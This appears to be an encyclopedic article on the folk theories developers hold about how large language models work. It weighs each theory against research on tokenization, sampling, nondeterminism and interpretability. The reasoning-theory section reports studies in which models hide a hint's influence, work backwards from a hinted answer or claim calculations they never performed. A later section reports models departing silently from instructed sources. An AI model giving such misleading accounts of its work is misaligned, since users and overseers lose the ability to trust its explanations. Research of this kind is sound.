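# Folk theories of large language models among developers and technical users

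## What a folk theory is, and what a language model does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on LLMs. Everyone who uses these products, or builds software on them, has some idea of how the model produces an answer. They may think that it looks the answer up, strings likely words together, works the problem out, runs like any other program, or thinks much as a person does. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. Both programmers and the general public hold them, and their beliefs about where an answer came from affect whether they check it.

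### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to predict what it will do. Norman's 1983 book chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* describes people doing arithmetic on hand-held calculators while talking through their actions. They pressed CLEAR several times on every kind of calculator, although only the four-function machine needed clearing between problems. Norman did not think this foolish, because one rule that works on every machine spares the user from remembering which machine needs what, and an extra key press takes almost no effort. In Norman's account, mental models are incomplete, unstable, and usually wrong in their technical detail, and people revise them only until they get a workable result.

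The term "folk theory" has a more social meaning. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) used "folk" for theories that a social group shares and that people pick up from everyday experience or from each other. They count as theories because they use abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted them with the theories specialists learn from scientific literature, a contrast that would seem to exclude most machine-learning engineers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) instead uses "folk" for a kind of explanation, whoever gives it, so a researcher can hold both a technical account and an informal one.

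Lin's usage suits developers better, partly because some folk theories of LLMs began as expert arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy about compression. According to Lin, these phrases became folk theories when people separated them from the original arguments and used them to explain everything an LLM does.

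Researchers often treat "mental model" and "folk theory" as the same thing, which Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) criticise in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal. But studies of mental models usually measure accuracy. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, asked 17 people with no background in computer science why a music recommender had picked each song, then scored them on their correct statements minus their incorrect ones. Studies of folk theories, by contrast, tend to examine what people believe and what they do as a result. They also cover a wider range of beliefs, including those about the motives of the company that built the system. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, observe that folk theory researchers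 care more about what the theories imply about users' perceptions than about whether the theories are correct.

The same belief can be studied as a mental model or as a folk theory. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who works with a coding agent, an LLM-based system that edits files and runs commands in a loop with little human input. The programmer believes that the agent cannot read any file named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software ignores. A study of mental models would count this belief as an error, while a study of folk theories would use it to explain why the programmer leaves sensitive data in those files, where the agent may read it and send it to an outside company.

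Mental models also differ in depth. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a system but not in detail how it works, while someone with a structural model also understands how and why it works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to an LLM writing assistant. A chatbot user with a functional model might know that summaries improve when they paste in the whole document. With a structural model, they would also know that this happens because the pasted text becomes part of the input from which the LLM predicts its answer.

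People can sometimes predict a system well without a structural model of it. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and told them nothing about the algorithm. The participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did well, even with LLM-based rankers, when the algorithm tracked a single familiar concept and applied it roughly as they would. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance, even for some very simple algorithms. Ranking posts is a much narrower task than answering open questions, so the result may not apply to chatbots. But it suggests that a developer could predict an LLM's behaviour on a well-defined sorting task while having the wrong idea of what goes on inside it.

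### Thermostats, viruses and news feeds

The classic example of a wrong theory that works comes from Kempton's study of home thermostats. He found two theories among Michigan residents. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. This is roughly what engineers believe. According to the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap or a gas pedal, and a higher setting makes the furnace produce more heat per minute. In fact, the furnace runs at one constant rate. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory, but he based this on little data: twelve people in his own focused interviews, 38 households in Wales and 43 college students in Massachusetts.

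The valve theory nonetheless leads to sensible behaviour much of the time. Its holders turn the heat up when the weather gets colder, which is right in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. A simple feedback theory gives no reason to do this. Holders of the valve theory also expect a lower setting to use less fuel, so they turn the heat down at night and save money. The feedback theory is the better one, but it can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. One woman told Kempton that her husband had used it to argue, incorrectly, that reheating the house in the morning would use up everything they had saved.

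People who hold the valve theory adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste fuel when they forget to turn it back down. The theory is also harder to improve, because a learner has to discard it to reach the engineers' full account, whereas the feedback theory only needs more detail.

Kempton's evidence is weaker on the link between theory and behaviour. His records of thermostat settings came from 26 New Jersey houses whose occupants he never interviewed, and he conceded that constant adjustment might reflect disagreement within the household about the temperature. Some people hardly act on any theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that about a quarter of households barely touched the controls.

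Folk theories do more harm in home computer security. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight among home users, four about viruses and four about hackers, and showed how people used them to justify ignoring expert advice. Botnets, networks of hijacked home computers, survive partly because they exploit the gaps in these beliefs. Even so, Wash and Rader (2011), in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, argued that a technically wrong model can still produce good security decisions, and that educators need not turn every user into a small-scale expert. Having no firm view may be worse, since Wash and Rader (2015), in *Too Much Knowledge?*, later surveyed US internet users and found that those with only weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say they protected themselves.

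Research on social media feeds extended the idea to systems whose workings users cannot inspect. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports interviews with 40 Facebook users and identifies ten folk theories of how the News Feed chose its posts. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people, then used further surveys to group the metaphors into underlying theories.

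LLMs are harder to form a theory about than any of these. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hoefer, gives three reasons. The same request can produce different output, conversing in ordinary language encourages people to picture something human, and developers can replace the model while the interface stays the same. People also bring habits from older technology. Hoefer tested an LLM-based voice calendar on 18 people, some of them computer science students. Several spoke to it in clipped commands, a habit they had learned from Siri or Zoom's transcription, although the calendar could handle long, rambling accounts of a day. The computer science students were the most cautious. This was a small convenience sample, so the result only hints that technical experience can supply wrong expectations as well as right ones.

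### How an LLM-based system produces an answer

An LLM-based system is a product that combines a model with instructions, tools, search, memory and filters. Many disagreements between folk theories arise because people have different parts of the system in mind.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that encodes something about the token's possible meanings. Successive layers then adjust each vector based on the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports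 equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

The model acquires its abilities in training. During pretraining, the developers run a vast quantity of text through the network. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure applies a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty. The trained model approximates how likely each continuation is, given everything before it, and can do this even for text that nobody has written before. Lin stresses that it is not a table of stored completions.

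Developers then tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and after that on human ratings of its answers. For reasoning models, they add training in which the model produces intermediate tokens before it answers and is rewarded for solving problems. According to Lin, the instruction tuning and the training on ratings change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the polite assistant can't be removed to leave a neutral model underneath. The developers freeze the weights when training ends. Chatting with the model does not change them, although a company may keep the conversation and use it to train a later version.

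When a user sends a message, the system assembles a block of text for the model. This text usually includes instructions from the product's developer that the user does not see, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Anything outside it has no effect on the answer, unless the model learned it in training.

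The model computes probabilities for the next token from this input. The system then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the output more predictable. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which makes it more varied. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. An explanatory script in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) contrasts this loop with earlier chatbots, whose programmers had hard-coded strict rules for what to output.

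A product can also connect the model to tools and stored information. When the model generates text in a particular format, the surrounding software treats it as a request to search the web, query a database or run code. The software then adds the result to the context, where it affects the next prediction. Some products also save notes about a user in external storage and insert them into later conversations. Information can therefore be in the weights, the context or external storage. Two products that use the same model may differ in whether they can find today's news or recall a user's name.

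### Five folk theories

Each of the five theories below picks out something real in this process, and none of them covers the whole of it.

People who hold the lookup theory believe that the model retrieves stored answers from a database or the web. Those who hold the autocomplete theory believe that it only continues text with likely words, and that this explains everything it does. Lin records "glorified autocomplete" as one of the standard slogans. Under the reasoning theory, the model works a problem out, and the steps it displays are the steps it took. Under the program theory, it behaves like ordinary code, so the same input gives the same output and the model carries out its instructions exactly. Under the mind theory, it has humanlike intentions, feelings or understanding.

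Two people can explain the same chatbot reply with different theories. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in such replies, some participants saw flattery or an authoritative tone as the system's attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that it was merely predicting text.

### A court case that does not exist

Suppose a freelance developer is in a dispute with a client over who owns some code, and asks a chatbot without web access for a court decision that supports the developer. The chatbot gives the names of two parties, a court, a year, a page reference and a paragraph on what the judge decided, but the case does not exist.

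The process described above accounts for this. Legal citations have a very regular form, so the model can reproduce the form with great confidence. But if the training text left no strong trace of a suitable case, many names and numbers are about equally plausible, and the system picks one token after another until it has a complete citation. Nothing compares the result with a register of real decisions. Datta and Dickerson (2023), in *Who's Thinking?*, made the general point early on that chatbots generate probabilistic output, which is different from search results, and that an entirely false answer can still sound very confident.

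What the developer does on discovering the problem depends on the theory.

| Theory | What the developer thinks went wrong | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The database has a bad entry, or the search fetched the wrong record | Rewords the query, or asks for a link to the source |
| Autocomplete | Nothing unusual; plausible text is all the model ever produces | Looks for cases elsewhere and stops asking chatbots about law |
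| Reasoning | The model made a mistake somewhere in its working | Asks it to go through the argument again step by step |
| Program | There is a bug, or the instructions were too loose | Adds "cite only real cases" to the prompt and runs it again |
| Mind | The chatbot lied, or bluffed to please | Confronts it and asks for an honest answer |

When a developer rewords the query, asks the model to show its working, tightens the prompt or demands honesty, the same weights process slightly different text. This can help, as the model may withdraw the invented case or produce a real one that appeared often in its training text. But it still has no register of cases to consult, so it may equally well apologise and invent another case, or supply a dead link. An instruction to cite only real cases makes some continuations more likely than others, but it does not make the model check that a case exists.

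The autocomplete theory works best here, much as the valve theory did. It is crude, but it leads the developer to a legal database. The drawback appears later, when the same developer has a real forty-page ruling to read and won't paste it into a chatbot for a summary, or refuses to try a product that searches case law and links to the judgments. The lookup theory could also have worked for someone who, like a librarian, looks up the original of every reference.

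People can hold more than one folk theory at once. Kempton suspected, without firm data, that most people held a mixture of his two. A developer can likewise add a stricter rule to the prompt and then ask the chatbot whether it is sure.

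## What each folk theory gets right and wrong about current systems

According to Lin, most folk errors about LLMs come from failing to make four distinctions. The first is between what a model learned to do in pretraining, which is to predict the next token, and what the finished product can do. The second is between the full range of answers a model might give, each with its own probability, and the one answer a user sees. The third is between information in the weights, in the context window and in external storage. The fourth is between competence at a task and agency, which means having beliefs, desires and intentions.

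Lin uses these distinctions to diagnose six misconceptions: that LLMs are just autocomplete, that they are the average of the internet, that they only memorise their training data, that they remember everything about a user (or nothing), that safety training is a removable filter, and that they think like humans (or understand nothing). These cover the lookup, autocomplete and mind theories fairly well, but none concerns whether a model's displayed reasoning is genuine or whether the same prompt gives the same output twice. The reasoning and program theories therefore need other evidence.

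### The lookup theory

The lookup theory is sometimes right about where an answer came from. LLMs can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, especially boilerplate and famous passages, and many products also run searches. The theory fails as a general account because, as Lin notes, most output recombines patterns from many sources rather than copying any of them.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. When researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, features for "Dallas is in Texas" became active and connected to features for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had simply stored an answer to the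 whole question, the swap would have made no difference. The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, but the result is good evidence that identifying the state was a step that affected the answer.

People who hold the lookup theory expect a missing record to produce a blank or an error message. Anthropic found something similar in Claude, a circuit that is active by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that circuit and the model answers. Claude declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name, but when the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, it said that he played chess. The same error can occur naturally when the model recognises a name but has no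 other information about the person. The refusal therefore depends on how familiar the name is, not on a search for the fact the user wants.

Real search can make a model's answers much more accurate. Lin cites a test on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, in which giving GPT-4 retrieved text improved its accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0% over GPT-4 without retrieval, with no change to its weights. The model still writes its answer token by token from the retrieved text, and it can misreport a page in its context window.

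The lookup theory also leads to wrong predictions about memory. A user who corrects a chatbot may think they have fixed the database for everyone, but the correction does not change the weights. Lin describes the opposite error, assuming that a chatbot keeps nothing because its weights are frozen. Many of the privacy risks lie in the logs and user profiles stored outside the model.

Some publishers' rules for authors partly reflect the same theory. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warn that LLMs may reproduce substantial text from existing sources. Lin agrees that this happens but argues that the wording distracts from the more common problem of uncredited paraphrase and borrowed lines of argument. An author who thinks of the model as a store of documents may run its text through a plagiarism checker, find no match, and wrongly conclude that there is nobody to cite.

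### The autocomplete theory

The autocomplete theory is correct that the model produces its answer by predicting one token after another. People are wrong to conclude from this that the model can only string together familiar phrases. Two slogans they use for this conclusion began as narrower claims.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is about models such as BERT and GPT-3. Much of the paper concerns the harms of web text that over-represents privileged groups, training sets too large for anyone to document, and research effort wasted on beating benchmarks. The parrot appears in a passage on why machine-generated text seems meaningful. Bender and colleagues argue that people make sense of language by working out what a speaker believes and intends, even when there is no speaker. They describe the language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences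 of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning.

Lin's view that other people stretched a broad critique into a general theory is mostly fair, but the original passage also made a strong claim about mechanism when it denied that the text was grounded in "any model of the world". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the critique clearly. Research on models' internals can test whether they stitch text together haphazardly, but it can't easily show whether a model means to communicate anything.

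The other slogan comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). The essay begins with a Xerox photocopier that compressed a floor plan and produced a sharp but incorrect copy, with the same area, 14.13 square metres, printed on three rooms of different sizes. Chiang compares an LLM to a similarly compressed copy of the web that keeps the gist and discards the exact words. On this view, a made-up fact is a compression error that looks as sharp as the text around it. This explains well why fluent text can be false. It also corrects the lookup theory, because it implies that the model retains few exact quotations.

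Others questioned the analogy almost immediately. The Computational Complexity blog post *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) proposed orange juice concentrate instead. In this analogy, training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and generation adds randomness back. The result is a new text of the same kind, whereas a JPEG would give a degraded copy of an old one.

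Chiang also set a test for when the analogy would stop applying. If a company was willing to train new models on an LLM's output, that would be a sign of the output's quality, and Chiang suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Developers now regularly train models on other models' output, and a 2026 survey of open-weight reasoning models lists this method, called distillation, among those in use. The test is only partly met, because Chiang wanted output as good as the input, and the model being trained is often smaller and weaker than the one it learns from. Still, distillation produces useful models, which is hard to square with the analogy's implication that repeated copying makes the result steadily worse.

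Arithmetic was Chiang's best evidence. GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to ten per cent with five-digit numbers, and its errors suggested that it did not carry the 1. Chiang reasoned that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic, and that GPT-3 had not done so. Anthropic later examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. This is a procedure for adding, though an odd one that differs from both of the simpler possibilities the researchers had considered, a memorised table of sums and the method taught in schools.

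The clearest evidence against the autocomplete theory comes from an experiment on planning. Anthropic's researchers gave the same model a line of verse that ended in "grab it" and found features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", already active before it began the next line. They had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported the finding as contrary to the belief that AI models are merely sophisticated autocomplete.

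Later work sets limits on how far this generalises. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead to it. Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model needs to have settled on "accountant" already. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights). All of them were good at producing "a" where it was right, but the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest was reliable with "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made performance on "an" worse, and boosting them in cases where the model had failed improved it sharply. With rhyming couplets, however, even the larger Qwen models seldom chose the earlier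 words of a line to lead to a rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why it matters to change a model's internal state as well as read it. In larger models from three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models continued to use the last word of the first line. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

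This kind of planning exists in some models but not others, and these studies tested simple tasks on models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a model can produce one token at a time and also prepare for later ones.

Mathematics poses a different problem for the theory. AI systems have proved statements that had remained open for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer has checked step by step. The systems could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. AlphaEvolve, one of the earlier systems Lin describes, uses an LLM to propose candidate solutions and a program to score them. On 67 problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on several.

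Each proof still came out one token at a time, as a defender of the autocomplete theory can point out. But this defense gives up the prediction that made the theory interesting, that an LLM can't go beyond what people have already written. A better defense is that some of the credit belongs to the checking program, which throws away the failures. Lin agrees that this approach works best where there are explicit criteria for scoring an answer. Success in mathematics is therefore a better guide to LLMs' performance on code with good tests than to their reliability on questions of contract law.

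Lin's own argument that the product matters more than the predictor is sound, but one of the examples is weak. GeneGPT, which connects the model Codex to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a benchmark where LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin comments that the predictor is unchanged, but this comparison is between Codex and a range of other LLMs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The FreshQA comparison is better evidence because it used the same model with and without retrieval.

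A variant of the autocomplete theory is that LLMs can produce only the average of the internet. Chatbots do often sound alike, and Lin cites research in which stories written with LLM help were judged more creative individually but were more similar to each other. This similarity is partly because companies set up their products with cautious instructions and settings that favour the most likely words. The same model can produce quite different text with a different prompt or setting.

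### The reasoning theory

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves the answer because each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next. The reasoning theory is right to that extent. Researchers have extensively tested the theory's further claim that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

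Displayed reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this more precisely in terms of the route information takes from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information passes through the written steps. The steps are enough to determine the answer, they include everything in the prompt that affected it, and changing them changes the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful when information goes straight from the prompt to the answer, and the written steps may then be only a plausible story.

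The usual test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in one earlier such study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations in that study were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one.

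Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not see one. Young takes the gap to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it, but final answers may also omit the acknowledgement because they are shorter.

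The size of that gap depends on the hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer left it out in 62.7% of cases where the hint involved unethical information, and in 38.7% of cases where the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. All these percentages are approximate. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

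Some researchers also dispute what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. People also leave things out when they explain their decisions. In the paper's experiments, sampling more chains of thought for the same question made it more likely that at least one would mention the hint. The paper interprets this as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning even when it went unmentioned. This evidence is not very strong, because extra samples make a mention more likely whenever the chance of one is above zero. But the distinction is fair, so if 40% of explanations acknowledge the hint, the other 60% are not necessarily false.

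Other tests do show models giving false accounts of their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Anthropic found both true and false accounts in Claude, which really did compute the square root of 64 when asked for the square root of 0.64, but sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that researchers could find no trace of when asked for the cosine of a large number.

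The difference between these cases may be whether the model needs the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the reasoning text, checks whether they carry through to what follows, and concludes that the text's role depends on the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work with similar findings. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't manage without it, but on other questions a model may keep writing steps long after it has reached an answer. This is mildly encouraging for people who use displayed reasoning to check hard problems, although the cosine example shows that a problem can also be so hard that the model makes up the steps.

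The most recent measurements complicate the practical advice. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found that the final answer step was less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. But unfaithfulness had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct.

Someone who holds the reasoning theory will therefore wrongly expect sound steps to guarantee that nothing else influenced the answer, and a mistake in the steps to produce a wrong answer. Models sometimes make an error in the written steps and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction. Checking the steps can still reveal a bad argument, but the user has to check the answer itself to find out whether it is right.

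### The program theory

An LLM is a program in the sense that it runs on a computer and its weights stay fixed while people use it. Given the same text, it should compute the same scores for the next token. But many users first notice that the same question gets different answers, mainly because the system draws tokens at random.

The temperature setting changes the odds of that draw by a simple formula. If the model gives token i a score z_i, and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

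p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The probability is proportional to exp(z_i/T), and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101.) At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is about 67%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which makes the top token more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the top token would be about 22,000 times as likely as the next one. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so systems instead pick the highest-scoring token every time.

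A model's output can still vary at temperature zero, though developers often choose that setting to make it repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

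Engineers also have a folk theory about this, commonly blaming the graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and might finish them in an unpredictable order. The researchers multiplied the same two matrices on such a chip 1,000 times and got an identical result every time. They found the main cause in the server, which saves time by processing requests from different users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits up long sums. Because computers round after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Most of these differences are tiny and have no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and from then on the model is continuing a different text.

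When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software is slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same cause and builds the fix into SGLang, a widely used program for running LLMs. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that differences in hardware and numerical precision can also change the output. A hosted model is thus deterministic only if other users' requests count as part of the input.

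The program theory leads developers to conclude from one good result that a prompt works, but the same prompt can produce a wide range of answers, and a product has to allow for them. It is just as mistaken to conclude that testing is pointless because output is random. The 1,000 Feynman texts differed in wording, but all gave the same date of birth and a correct birthplace.

The theory also claims that a model obeys its instructions. This is mostly true, but an instruction in a prompt competes with what the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required faithfulness to a source text. For sources the study classed as "opposing", a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning chains that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. GPT-4o typically failed by departing from the source without comment.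 DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are no longer current, so the percentages may not describe newer models. Silent departures are the harder problem for a developer because nothing in the output shows that the model didn't follow the instruction.

Developers also can't always remove unwanted behaviour by deleting a rule. Lin's example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its official app has filters, written as ordinary software, that interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Anyone can run the model without those filters because its weights are public. But its developers also trained some of the censorship into the weights, so independent groups had to retrain or edit the model to reduce it.

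### The mind theory

People often talk about machines as if they had minds. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of a phone that "thinks we're in the car park". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Shanahan argues that this is harmless with everyday devices because nobody asks a watch to try harder next time. With LLMs, it is harder to remember that such talk is figurative, because telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers.

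The mind theory is right that treating a chatbot as if it understood a request is often the quickest way to predict what it will do. Lin accepts that current models have substantial functional understanding, meaning they can use information appropriately across tasks. People disagree about what else this implies.

Shanahan's deflationary argument compares two answers to the same question. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob knows Alice, wants to inform her, and could check a map if she doubted him. A simple question-answering system built on an LLM gives her the same answer, essentially by calculating which words are likely to follow the question. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't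 knowledge of any fact. An LLM can contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but that doesn't imply that it has beliefs.

This argument is more limited than people sometimes assume. Shanahan applies it most firmly to the bare model. He sees no category mistake in asking whether a whole system that includes the model has beliefs, though he thinks a simple chatbot has none because it has no contact with a world against which to test its words. He explicitly leaves open the possibility that some LLM-based system could deserve that description. He wrote this in 2022. An agent that runs code, reads the error message and changes its approach does have something outside itself to check against. Knowing how the agent works doesn't settle whether that is enough for belief, because the answer depends on what belief requires.

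Shanahan holds that the mechanisms inside a bare model can't be sensitive to whether a statement is true. In Anthropic's findings about familiar names, the circuit that makes Claude decline to answer questions about Michael Batkin is sensitive to whether the model has information about him, which is more useful than sensitivity to the likelihood of the next word. But the circuit's misfires show that it still isn't sensitive to truth.

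Lin tries to avoid treating LLMs as either minds or parrots, but the taxonomy claims too much. Lin's working model is that these systems lack "human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, or phenomenal consciousness" (subjective experience). Yet Lin writes in the conclusion that the framework does not settle whether LLMs genuinely understand, reason, possess agency or warrant moral standing. The qualifier "human-like" resolves part of this conflict, because a system might understand in some other way, but it doesn't help with consciousness. The distinction between competence and agency shows that fluent writing doesn't prove there is a mind, but it can't show that there isn't one. Lin rightly criticises publishers for building a "strong cognitive thesis" into their policies by stating that LLMs cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking, but the working model's flat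 denial of consciousness is the same sort of thesis.

In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest assessing each capacity separately, since evidence that a system can plan is not evidence that it feels anything. They also coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The impression may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. But they add that this tendency does not make every psychological description of an AI system wrong.

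The review also considers an opposing argument from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. The impression of talking to someone soon broke down with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, but it can survive a long conversation with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply first that LLMs can become less accurate over many turns, so the impression may not last, and second that even a system that stayed consistent might only make the illusion stronger. The second reply is better, because newer models may well overcome the decline in accuracy. But someone who discounts all conversational evidence in this way will have to look for signs of a mind elsewhere, perhaps in how the system works inside.

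The mind theory makes some predictions that are known to be wrong, such as that a model can report how it reached a result. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but it had computed the sum along two parallel paths. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. So when a developer asks a chatbot why it made a mistake, the reply may be a reasonable guess at the usual cause, but it isn't a reliable record of what happened.

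The theory can also lead people to blame the wrong party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a customer received false information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible and held the airline liable.

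## How people explain chatbots in interviews and focus groups

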